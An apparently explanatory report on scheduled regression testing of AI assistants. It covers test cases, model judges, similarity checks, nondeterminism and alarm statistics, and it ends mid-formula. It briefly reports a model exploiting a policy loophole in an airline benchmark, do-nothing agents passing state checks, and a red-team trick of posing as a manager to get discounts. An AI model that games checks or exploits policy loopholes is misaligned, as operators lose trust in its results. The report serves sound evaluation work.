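# Scheduled automated testing of generative models against expected outputs

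## What scheduled automated validation is

Scheduled automated validation checks whether a product built on a generative model still behaves acceptably. A team keeps a set of prompts and writes down what an acceptable answer to each must contain. Every night or after every change, software sends the prompts, grades the answers and compares the results with earlier ones. The practice comes from regression testing in software engineering, where developers rerun old tests after each change to see whether they have broken something that used to work.

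Teams have more reason to do this with generative models. The company that hosts a model can change it without much notice, and hosted providers rarely expose version identifiers or detailed update notices (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). A team's own changes can also make results worse in ways that are hard to predict. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, a small open model, on answering questions from supplied documents and citing them. Adding generic rules to the prompts cut passes from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. Many companies would have no way of noticing such a drop. In a survey of 27 AI product companies, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating them.

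The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, calls the practice "continuous validation" in its AI Exchange, a guide to securing AI systems. OWASP's *General controls* defines it as "frequently testing the behaviour of the model against an appropriate test set". The tests check that the model still meets its acceptance criteria. The guide emphasizes sudden, lasting changes that an attacker might cause by tampering with the training data or the model, but the same tests also detect system failures and outdated models. OWASP recommends testing after training, before deployment, and periodically in operation where the risk of tampering is not acceptable. It also advises storing the test data separately from the model, so that an attacker who gains access to one does not automatically gain access to the other.

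### A support assistant with fifty tests

Most organisations need to test more than "the model" that OWASP writes of. For example, an online shop that sells kitchen appliances might have an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. The shop rents the model from a provider, and the shop's developers have added a prompt with instructions, a folder of policy documents that the assistant searches, and a tool for looking up orders. The *system under test* is all of this together, as customers use it. Replacing a policy document changes the system under test, even though the model is the same.

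A *test case* is one prompt, or one scripted conversation, together with its expected output. The *expected output* is a description of what an acceptable answer must or must not contain or do. In one of the shop's test cases, a customer writes that she bought a kettle five weeks ago, never opened it, and wants to return it. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, so the answer must tell her the period has ended and must not promise a refund. Many wordings could satisfy this. The *check*, which software engineers call a test oracle, is the procedure for deciding whether a particular answer does. It can be as simple as a search for a number, or it can be a second language model that reads and grades the answer, called a *model judge* (often "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature).

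The shop has 50 test cases: 20 on returns and refunds, 12 on deliveries, 10 on accounts and payments, and 8 in which the customer wants something that the assistant must refuse or pass to a person. The whole set is the *test suite*, which software runs at two every morning. *Scheduled validation* means running a suite like this automatically, at set times or after specified events such as a new prompt, and comparing the results with earlier runs. The *pass rate* is the share of outputs in a run that the check accepts. On a typical night, 47 of the 50 outputs pass, giving a pass rate of 94%.

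Fifty test cases is a realistic number. Commey suggests 50 to 200, few enough to run on every change. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) used a core bank of 50 prompts to test a marketing assistant, and one run of 50 tests took a little over three minutes.

### One run, step by step

At two o'clock a program sends the 50 prompts to the assistant by the same route that customers' messages take. It records each answer and anything that might later explain it, such as the documents the assistant retrieved, the tools it called, and the time it took. The program then applies the checks and marks each test case as a pass or a fail.

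The program then compares the results with those of earlier runs. It has to compare individual cases as well as totals, because the totals show only the net change. For example, if 47 cases passed yesterday and 43 pass tonight, six cases may have started failing while two others started passing. If the difference is larger than a limit the team has set, the program alerts a person.

That limit can cover several measures. In Maiorano's study, software tested each new version of the marketing assistant on five measures and promoted it if it met every target. The software rejected a version that fell below 70% of any target and held the rest for an engineer to review. Over 38 runs, it promoted 36 versions and rejected two. Both rejected versions had a task success rate of 100%, but only half of their answers that needed a source cited one, against a target of 80%. A rule that checked only task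 success would have promoted them. However, both rejections came in the first two runs and were for the same fault, so they are weak evidence of how well such a rule works in general.

In the morning, an employee at the shop reads the six new failures. Four are about returns. A colleague uploaded a new policy the previous afternoon that extends the return period to 45 days, so the assistant is now right to accept the five-week-old kettle, and the expected outputs for those four cases are out of date. The other two cases pass when she runs them again.

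This example shows the difference between three terms. *Drift* is a lasting change in how the system under test behaves, as opposed to random variation between runs. The answers about returns have drifted, as the shop wanted. A *regression* is a test case that used to pass and now fails because the system got worse. There are no regressions here. A *false alarm* is a reported failure or drift where the behaviour is acceptable or unchanged. All six failures are false alarms, four because the new behaviour is acceptable and two because the behaviour did not change. If the assistant had started accepting old kettles without a new policy, the same four failures would have been regressions. The recorded answers might look identical in both situations, so telling them apart requires someone who knows what the shop wants.

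The last step is to respond. Here the employee accepts the change and corrects the four test cases. If it were a real regression, she could roll the assistant back to its previous version. OWASP also lists carrying on if the fault is temporary and tolerable, restricting the system to less risky tasks, having people oversee its output, or switching it off.

When test cases are corrected, results from before and after the correction are no longer comparable. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore proposes a frozen suite, which runs whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. A frozen suite becomes outdated, however, while letting the suite grow makes the trend difficult to interpret. Maiorano let the suite grow from 59 test cases to 133, and the success rate drifted downwards, which the study attributes to harder tests.

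### GitLab's daily runs in 2024

An early industrial example is GitLab, which makes a platform where software teams store and manage their code. GitLab (2024) described how its staff tested the company's AI features with a library of thousands of prompts and target answers. Staff had learned that "many times fixing one thing breaks three others", and they ran these tests daily during active development. An engineer would try a new prompt on a small subset, then on a broader one. After release, staff ran the full set again and compared the results with the previous day's.

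On 9 April 2024, the daily results showed that the score for similarity to reference answers had fallen from 0.89 to 0.61 on requests to explain a piece of code. GitLab's *Investigation of Duo Chat Regressions post using Claude-3 Sonnet Instead of Claude-2* reports that the chat assistant had moved from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to the newer Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked to explain a two-line function that adds two numbers, the old model gave an explanation after the label "Final Answer", where GitLab's software expected it. The new model repeated the code and stopped, and users then saw the stock message "I don't see how I can help. Please give better instructions!"

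The staff first suspected only the new model, but then noticed that the prompt had changed too, because the newer model took its instructions in a different form. The daily run showed the date and size of the drop, but the staff had to compare the requests and replies to find the cause. The problem was a mismatch between the model's reply and the software that read it, which is a good reason to test the whole system.

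GitLab's *Investigation on Duo Chat regression for Issue-epic* (2024) describes a smaller but more puzzling drop eight days earlier. Similarity on questions about planning records fell from 0.84 to 0.81, and the stock message appeared 38 times instead of 16. The staff could not reproduce the problem the next day, but they suspected recent code changes.

GitLab's current guidance relies on ordinary software tests for much of this work. *Testing AI features* tells developers to use prepared replies instead of a real model in most tests. A few tests with real models run continuously, but they check fixed elements such as the chatbot's name, not the generated text. Tests with prepared replies are fast and repeatable, but they could hardly have caught the failure of 9 April, which appeared only when a real model answered. GitLab's *AI feature development playbook* therefore treats evaluating generated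 content as an additional task with its own datasets.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A simple program rarely fails a test one day and passes it the next. A function that adds two numbers returns the same sum every time, so one wrong result shows that something is broken. A generative model can produce different outputs from the same input, partly by design. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

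Commey notes that repeated runs can give slightly different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable word. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes this mainly to varying server load. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one is picked, and everything after that word may then differ.

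An organisation that runs its own servers can remove this variation if it accepts slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports repeatable outputs with an average slowdown of about 34%. The shop rents its model, so it probably cannot do this. Repeatable outputs also would not help much with the other half of the problem, which is that many differently worded answers are equally good, and a test that requires one exact sentence will reject most of them.

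As a result, a test can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes. This is why the two cases at the shop failed at night and passed in the morning. *CASPER* (2026) takes up a proposal to look for regressions in groups of related test cases, since a single failure is too little evidence and an average over the whole suite can hide a problem confined to one topic. The shop's 20 cases on returns would form one such group.

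### What AI can take over, and what it need not

Models can help with these tests by writing test cases, or at least by drafting variations on a customer's question for an employee to accept or discard. They can also play the customer. A fixed script works poorly for testing conversations, because a reply such as "yes, that one" makes no sense if the assistant has asked something unexpected. People can improvise, but *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes human role-play as slow, expensive and inconsistent. The paper instead uses a model to generate the customer's side, and calls for validating this simulated customer before anyone relies on the results.

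In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) gave simulated users a personality, a goal and limited patience. A full evaluation cost $0.17, cheap enough to run daily. The simulated users exposed a fault that single-question tests miss. The assistant would correctly say which option scored highest but, when the user asked it to apply that option, would only point to the settings panel. It answered correctly and then failed to act in 23% of the scenarios that combined a question with a request for action.

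The third job is grading, and model judges already do much of it. The fourth is diagnosis, where a model can group the failures from a nightly run and suggest a common cause. *PRISM* (2026) goes further by automating prompt repair after drift.

An ordinary program can send prompts, store answers, count passes and perform many of the checks. If a customer asks how many orders she has placed, software can compare the number in the answer with the database. *GAUGE* (2026) tested a simpler check, which only records whether a conversation reached its end. On a set of working and deliberately broken assistants, this free check had a correlation of 0.87 with a verifiable measure of success, compared with 0.80 for the full procedure with a model judge. The broken assistants mostly failed by stopping early, which the simple check detects. Detecting failures of meaning still required the judge, which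 cost $0.60 per decision.

People remain heavily involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 74% of survey respondents relied on human checking, 52% on model judges and 42% on fixed rules, and many combined them. In follow-up interviews, every team that used a model judge also had people review outputs. At the shop, a model might well have guessed that the new policy explained the four failures, but the shop would still have to decide whether it really meant to take back five-week-old kettles.

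### Benchmarks, live monitoring and red teaming

Scheduled validation resembles a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, and can even use the same questions, but the results are used differently. The shop might run a benchmark once to choose a model and then have no further use for the score. Scheduled validation compares a system with its own past results, and an individual failure is something to investigate. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) calls its 519 questions for a data-analysis assistant a benchmark, but its data cover 574 runs in 52 days, at about three hours per run. This report counts that as validation because the questions are rerun as the assistant changes and the results are used to investigate regressions.

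Monitoring of live traffic examines what real customers ask and what the assistant tells them. Its advantage is that customers ask things no test author thought of. But nobody has written expected outputs for those questions, and by the time monitoring finds a bad answer, a customer has already received it. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, distinguishes monitoring from scheduled testing. "Continuous evaluation" grades a sample of live traffic, while "scheduled evaluation" uses test datasets to detect drift. OWASP's "continuous validation" is thus closer to Microsoft's scheduled evaluation. The shop can turn a real question into a test case by removing the customer's details, writing an expected output and adding the question to the suite.

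*Red teaming* is an open-ended search by people, often with tools, for harmful or unwanted behaviour that nobody has yet written a test for. OWASP's *AI security testing* similarly distinguishes validation, which uses inputs and outputs that represent intended behaviour, from security testing, which simulates attacks. Microsoft also offers "scheduled red teaming", which is scheduled validation with hostile prompts if the software replays a stored list of attacks with known acceptable responses, but part of the red-teaming search if it makes up new attacks as it runs. The shop's eight refusal cases might include a customer who poses as the manager to get a discount code. Once someone has thought of that trick, the nightly run can repeat it.

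## Stating an expected output and checking it

An expected output divides a system's possible answers to a prompt into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For the five-week-old kettle, under the shop's original 30-day policy, many differently worded refusals are acceptable. A *reference answer*, a good reply that someone writes in advance, is only one of them. The check sorts actual answers into the two groups, and it can fail an acceptable answer or pass an unacceptable one by mistake.

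Sometimes the problem is how the expected output is stated, not how it is checked. If two people at the shop understand "handle the complaint properly" differently, no procedure can apply it correctly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, says that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a good test case. It also advises writing a reference answer and confirming that it passes every check, to show that the test case is solvable and the checks work.

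### Exact text and fixed formats

Exact match, the strictest check, compares the answer with a stored text character by character. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to cancel order 4417, and the expected output is "Order 4417 is cancelled." Exact match fails the answer "I've cancelled order 4417 for you", which is just as good, and passes the expected sentence even if the assistant never cancelled the order.

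Exact match suits tasks with one short right answer. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (Ueno, Kogo and colleagues, 2025) lists it for answering questions and for extracting items such as names from a text, but not for summaries. Exact match can also reject a correct number because it is rounded differently. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after staff fixed this and other faults and ran the model in less restrictive software.

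A team can loosen the check by searching the answer for a required word or number. A search for "30 days" accepts many correct wordings, but it also accepts wrong answers such as "The 30 days are over, but I'll refund you anyway."

Format rules test the shape of an answer and ignore most of its content. A *schema* lists the fields a record must have and what each may contain. When the shop's assistant hands a customer over to a person, it must produce a record with an order number, a date and a reason from a fixed list. A schema check passes a well-formed record that contains another customer's order number, but fails a correct record that gives the date as "3 May" instead of "2026-05-03". The failure is a mistake if the record is for a colleague, who would understand the date, but it may be justified if another program has to read the record.

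### Running code and reading logs

When the output is code, software can run it and check the result. Suppose the shop's staff also ask the assistant for figures from the order database, and it writes queries to get them. One test case is the question "How many orders arrived late last week?" The check runs the assistant's query on a small test database where the developers have put seven late orders, and passes the query if the result is 7. The assistant can write the query in any way that works. But the check fails a correct query that returns the week's dates next to the 7, because it accepts only a single value. It also can't catch a query that wrongly counts cancelled orders if the test database contains none.

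Such tests can also depend on details the prompt never mentioned. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, which found that a test could look for a script in a specific location when the task had not said where to save it.

An assistant that acts for customers also leaves a log of the tools it called and the values it passed to them. For the cancelled order, the shop could require a call that looks up the order and then one that cancels it. This test would fail an assistant that skips the lookup because the customer has already supplied everything it needs, and would pass one that makes both calls but wrongly tells the customer that her money will arrive today. Anthropic found that requiring a particular sequence of calls makes tests too rigid, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author did not expect. It recommends grading what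 the agent produced instead.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks simulated airline and retail support conversations by comparing the database at the end of each conversation with its expected state. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested this check by taking the record of a successful conversation and corrupting a single database entry. The score correctly fell from 1 to 0.

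The check works less well when the right action is to change nothing. In one airline task, a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket and the agent should refuse. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The kettle test has the same weakness, since an assistant that crashed before replying would issue no refund, so the shop has to check both the database and the reply.

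### Similarity to a reference answer

Similarity checks accept answers that are close enough in meaning to a reference answer. A model first turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Software then compares the two lists, $a$ and $b$, by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and an answer passes if its similarity is above a threshold the team chooses.

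In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare answers with their source documents sentence by sentence. To measure whether an answer is grounded in the documents, they score each answer sentence by its similarity to the closest document sentence, then average the scores. If three sentences score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7, and the third sentence is the one to inspect for an invented claim. To measure completeness, they instead score each document sentence by its similarity to the closest answer sentence.

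A false answer can be very close to a true one. Suppose the shop's reference answer is "Your 30-day return period has ended, so we cannot refund the kettle." The reply "Your 30-day return period has not ended, so we can refund the kettle" would probably score very high, though it is the mistake the test should catch. The correct reply "That's five days too late, I'm afraid" would probably score lower.

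*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found the same problem on a large scale. It asked models about researchers and compared about 128,000 replies with reference descriptions. Replies that showed real knowledge of the person had a mean similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the others, many of which were fluent inventions. The two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them, because even an invented biography of a computer scientist is about computer science.

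Tests with artificial errors can hide this weakness. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embedding-based detection on false answers made by swapping answers between questions, and the method flagged no correct answers. When the false answers came from ChatGPT instead, the method flagged every correct answer too. A team that tests its similarity check only on obviously wrong answers will therefore trust it too much. Similarity checks are better at revealing large changes, such as when GitLab's assistant stopped giving explanations.

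One remedy is to use similarity only to find the sentence to compare. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) splits a medical summary into single statements and uses cosine similarity to find the closest statement in the patient's record for each one. Separate logical checks then test whether the two agree. One check looks for words such as "denies" or "without" and fails the pair if only one statement is negated. The same check would catch the wrong reply about the kettle.

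### Fitting scores to human ratings

The shop cannot tell from a similarity of 0.83 whether a person would accept the answer. The Human-Calibrated Automated Testing framework of Sudjianto and colleagues converts such scores into estimates of human judgement. It is for systems that answer from a fixed set of documents, particularly in banks. It groups the documents by topic, samples from every group, and has a language model write test questions about the samples. Sudjianto and colleagues prefer embeddings to model judges because a judge may make the same errors as the model it grades, and because a bank may have to explain how it graded an answer.

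The conversion has two stages. In the first, people mark a sample of answers as acceptable or not, and a logistic regression finds the S-shaped curve that best relates the scores $s$ to their marks:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 s)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that a person would accept an answer with score $s$, and $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the regression coefficients fitted to the marks. A score of 0.83 might mean an 85% chance of acceptance.

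The second stage, *conformal prediction*, determines which answers the software can judge without a person. It needs another sample that people have marked, say 99 answers. For each one, the software computes an error, which is 1 minus the probability the first stage gave to the person's verdict. To be right about 90% of the time, it sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.7, the software keeps every verdict on a new answer that has a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When an answer has an 85% chance of acceptance, the software keeps only "acceptable", because "unacceptable" has a probability of 15%, and the answer passes automatically. When the chance is 55%, it keeps both verdicts and sends the answer to a person.

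Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it cannot restore information that the score has lost. If the right and the wrong reply about the kettle both score 0.95, they get the same probability. The 90% also holds only if new answers are statistically similar to the marked ones. Scheduled validation is meant to detect when answers stop resembling earlier ones, so the calibration is least reliable just after the kind of change the shop wants to detect. A team would need people to mark fresh answers after a new model arrives. Sudjianto and colleagues warn that the human sample may be too small or too uniform. They illustrate the method but do not report how often its verdicts matched people's on new answers.

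### Comparing two outputs

Some requirements concern a pair of answers. Suppose two customers report the same late parcel to a shop, one in polished English and one with many spelling mistakes. The shop wants both to get the same delivery date and the same compensation. A check can compare the two replies without anyone writing down the right date. However, it will pass two replies that give the same wrong date, and it may fail a good pair if one customer gets a £5 voucher and the other gets £5 of store credit.

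*Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a UNESCO playbook (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025), gives a harder case, in which a model is asked twice for a paragraph on a pupil's aptitude for mathematics. Chineme is "a woman student" and David is "a male student". Both hand in homework on time, score between B and A+, never fail and do not raise their hands in class. The model ends its paragraph on David by calling him "a capable math student with the potential to excel further". It also describes Chineme as capable, but with "potential for further growth if given opportunity to build confidence" and take part actively.

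A teacher could accept either sentence alone. Chineme does not raise her hand, so advice about confidence seems reasonable, and there is no good reason for a check of her assessment alone to fail it. But David does not raise his hand either. The playbook points out that the model presents his success as almost inevitable and hers as dependent on support. A check can detect this difference only if it covers both assessments.

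However, one pair is weak evidence of gender bias. The model might have written something different about either pupil on a second run. Chineme is a Nigerian name, so the example also cannot separate gender from ethnic origin. The playbook warns against condemning a whole system because of one biased result, and it encourages participants to change the details many times.

A scheduled test could use many names of similar origin for each gender, run each prompt several times, and count how often the assessment makes success conditional on support. The expected output would be that the rates for the two genders differ by no more than a chosen amount. Someone still has to decide which phrases count as conditional, and a check that counts words may miss a difference in tone.

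### Written rubrics

The loosest kind of check is a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language that a person or a model judge applies to the answer. In Anthropic's example, a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer must show empathy, explain the resolution clearly and base its answer on the company's policy.

At the shop, a grader using these criteria could fail a correct one-line reply to a customer who only wanted to know whether her refund had gone through, because the reply shows no empathy. The grader could also pass a warm, clear reply that misstates a condition of the returns policy, if they don't check the policy closely. Anthropic suggests having a model judge grade each criterion separately and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The judge's grades must also be compared with those of human graders to check its accuracy.

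Teams combine several kinds of check. Anthropic's example adds to the rubric a database check that the refund went through, a log check that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than 100, and a ten-turn limit. These stricter checks may catch a fault that the rubric misses.

### Comparing constraints instead of wording

Regulated companies need to show an auditor what they tested and why. Zhiyin Zhou's *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, from January 2026, assigns tests to each of six risks. To catch factual errors, experts write "golden sets" of questions, each with the facts its answer must contain. For harmful or out-of-scope advice, the expected output is a refusal or a redirection. To test privacy, developers plant invented names and record numbers in the documents, and software searches the answers for them. Paired prompts, like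 those about Chineme and David, test for bias.

The framework reuses these tests for the last two risks, instability and deliberate misuse. Red teamers search for attacks, and the team turns some of the successful ones into permanent test cases. The frozen regression suite is a small set of the factual, policy, privacy and bias tests, chosen to cover the main tasks and earlier failures. The software runs the same checks on each new version's answers. It looks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and does not require the wording to match earlier answers.

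Under this rule, the shop's assistant can rephrase every reply after a model update without triggering an alarm, whereas exact match would flag every rephrased reply. However, the tests check only the constraints that someone has written down. If the new model becomes curt with customers and no constraint covers tone, every test still passes. When exact wording matters, such as a sentence that a contract must include, the team can make that sentence a constraint.

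The framework matches the amount of testing to the change. A new model provider might require the full suite and new red teaming, while a small prompt edit might need only some of the tests. But the framework sets no pass marks, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations. The paper takes examples of failures from an assistant in a clinical research platform but reports no test results from it. The framework is best read as a plan for organising tests that has not yet been shown to reduce errors.

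### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

A well-known dispute shows how much the choice of check can matter. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In the paper's first version, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. They also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

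Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in a test of whether GPT-4 could recognize primes were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". A test with only primes therefore gives the March version nearly full marks and the June version almost none, even though neither version usually did the necessary divisions.

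Chen and colleagues added 500 non-prime numbers in a revised version, in which accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a much smaller drop but still a large one. If the results on the primes stayed the same, the March version was right on about 70% of the non-primes, which is better than always guessing "prime". The difference from Narayanan and Kapoor's result may come from the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, which removes the easy ones, such as those ending in 5.

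The shop could make the same mistake by testing only returns that the assistant should refuse. An assistant that refused every return would then pass every test. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude chatbot, it guarded against this by including both questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory.

The programming result depended on formatting. The June version often put markers around its code that chat programs use to display code neatly. LeetCode, the website that ran the programs, could not run code with these markers. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not tested whether the code itself was correct. For the revised study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the code again. GPT-4's score then rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

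Which figure is right depends on the system under test. The June version was better for a programmer who copies code from a chat window, but much worse for a company whose software ran the model's output directly. The prompt had asked for code only. Output format also affected a test of a question-answering program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia, but there the share of exactly matching answers rose, from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one of the March failures, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the program could not read the format.

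Narayanan and Kapoor explain the dispute by distinguishing *capability*, what a model can do with a suitable prompt, from *behaviour*, what it does with a particular prompt. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but they agreed that its behaviour had changed and that such changes can break products. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that later studies have also found changes in deployed models. A company that relies on a fixed prompt mainly needs to know about behaviour. Checking format and content separately is useful because it identifies failures of format alone, which may take only a few lines of code to fix.

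### When experts disagree about what is acceptable

When experts disagree about the expected output, the remedy depends on why they disagree. Suppose a customer's kettle stops working after six weeks. The shop's returns manager expects the assistant to refuse a refund because the 30-day refund period is over. The shop's lawyer expects it to mention the customer's legal rights over faulty goods. If the prompt did not make clear that the kettle was faulty, the test's author should rewrite it. If both experts understood the prompt, they disagree about what the shop should do, and someone with authority over the policy has to decide.

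Research projects usually settle disagreements between raters by a fixed procedure. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) had two people rate answers independently and a third settle their disagreements. *ProactBench* (2026) used the majority verdict where at least three people had rated an answer. Both procedures produce a single label, but they can hide a serious objection, such as when two sales staff outvote a lawyer who thinks the shop might be breaking the law.

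Another option is to use a deliberately strict judge. To screen material for a benchmark, *Dr-CiK* (2026) chose model judges that tended to reject borderline cases when they disagreed with the human majority. This works well when a project can tolerate losing some good material. In a nightly test, the same strictness would cause false alarms, so the shop might reserve it for costly mistakes, such as promising refunds it does not owe.

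The experts' interests sometimes differ too. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test in a successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says this was a better solution for the user, but an airline might well want the test to count it as a failure. Chowdhury and colleagues ask subject experts to help define good and bad outcomes. They warn that the participants' viewpoints will shape the results and recommend including people from different economic, social and cultural backgrounds.

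For regulated software, Zhou recommends assigning the design, running and review of tests to named roles, for example by separating developers from independent testers and domain experts. The organisation should also decide in advance which results block a release. In the faulty kettle case, the shop's owner might agree with the lawyer. The test's author would then add the customer's legal rights to the expected output, with a note of who decided and when. If the owner accepts either reply, the expected output should allow both.

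## Telling a real change from random variation

The same question can get a good answer one night and a bad one the next, so it helps to think of each test case as having a *pass probability*, the share of outputs the check would accept if the case were run many times on an unchanged system. A regression is a fall in this probability. Testers can only estimate the probability from a limited number of runs.

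On the night after the shop changed its returns policy, two cases failed, then passed when the employee reran them. Both were false alarms, but one passing rerun was weak evidence of that. Suppose a healthy case passes 98% of the time and a damaged one 70%. A healthy case will fail and then pass about 2% of the time (0.02 × 0.98), and a damaged one 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). If one case in a hundred is damaged on a given night, a case that fails and then passes still has about a 10% chance of being damaged.

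### Variation at temperature zero

Answers can vary even at temperature zero because of rounding errors. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A graphics processor gives the same result each time it repeats the same calculation, but the software splits up long sums differently when the number of requests in a batch changes.

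Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) were the same in all 1,000 runs. The answers first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order every time, all 1,000 answers were identical.

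Numerical variation affects some answers more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has a negligible effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The amount of variation also depends on the number format. In tests reported by *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the top word varied roughly four to eleven times as much with the common BF16 format as with FP16, which keeps more digits.

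Developers can also fix the seed, the starting value of the random number generator used to pick words. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls the randomness of sampling but not the numerical differences. Even with perfect repeatability, the shop would only see the same draw every night, and after a model update it would be comparing one draw from the old model with one from the new. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. If customers use the assistant at a higher temperature, the tests should use that temperature too.

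### How many failures should raise an alarm

Suppose the shop has repaired its weakest test cases, so that each of the 50 passes 98% of the time when nothing is wrong, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 pass is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A rule that every case must pass therefore gives a false alarm on 64% of nights. Staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

Running each case five times and taking the majority verdict reduces false alarms but can miss a real decline. A healthy case fails three or more of the five runs with a probability of about 0.00008, so the whole suite gives a false alarm on only 0.4% of nights. However, a case whose pass rate has fallen to 70% still usually passes the majority vote. The majority rule detects it on 16% of nights, compared with 30% for a single run.

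The majority rule discards information because it treats three passes out of five the same as five. A healthy case fails twice or more in five runs only about once in 260 nights, so even two failures are worth investigating. The shop could also run every case once, rerun only the failures 20 times each, and raise an alarm if a case fails at least three of the 20.

In a *sequential test*, the results so far determine whether to run the case again after each output. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts a method by the statistician Abraham Wald to AI agents, and reports that it needed 78% fewer trials than testing with a fixed number of runs. For the shop, each case could start the night with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 15, because a failure is 15 times as likely from a case with a 70% pass rate as from one with a 98% pass rate (0.30/0.02). Each pass multiplies it by 0.70/0.98,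 or about 0.71. Software keeps running the case until the score reaches 1,000, which raises an alarm, or falls below 0.1, which clears the case. Seven passes in a row from the start clear the case, and three failures in a row raise the alarm.

| Rule | Average outputs on a normal night | Nights with a false alarm | Nights on which it flags a case that has fallen to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per case, alarm on any failure | 50 | 64% | 30% |
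| Five runs per case, alarm on three or more failures | 250 | 0.4% | 16% |
| Five runs per case, alarm on two or more failures | 250 | 18% | 47% |
| One run per case, then 20 reruns of each failure, alarm on three or more further failures | about 70 | 0.7% | 29% |
| Sequential test | about 430 | at most 5% | at least 90% |

Rerunning the failures is the most efficient method here. It finds the damaged case almost twice as often as the majority rule, with less than a third of the outputs. The sequential test is far more sensitive, but it needs more outputs and is designed to detect a fall in the pass rate to 70%. A case that has fallen only to 90% passes seven times in a row 48% of the time, and the test would then miss the change.

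### What a clean record shows

If every output fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

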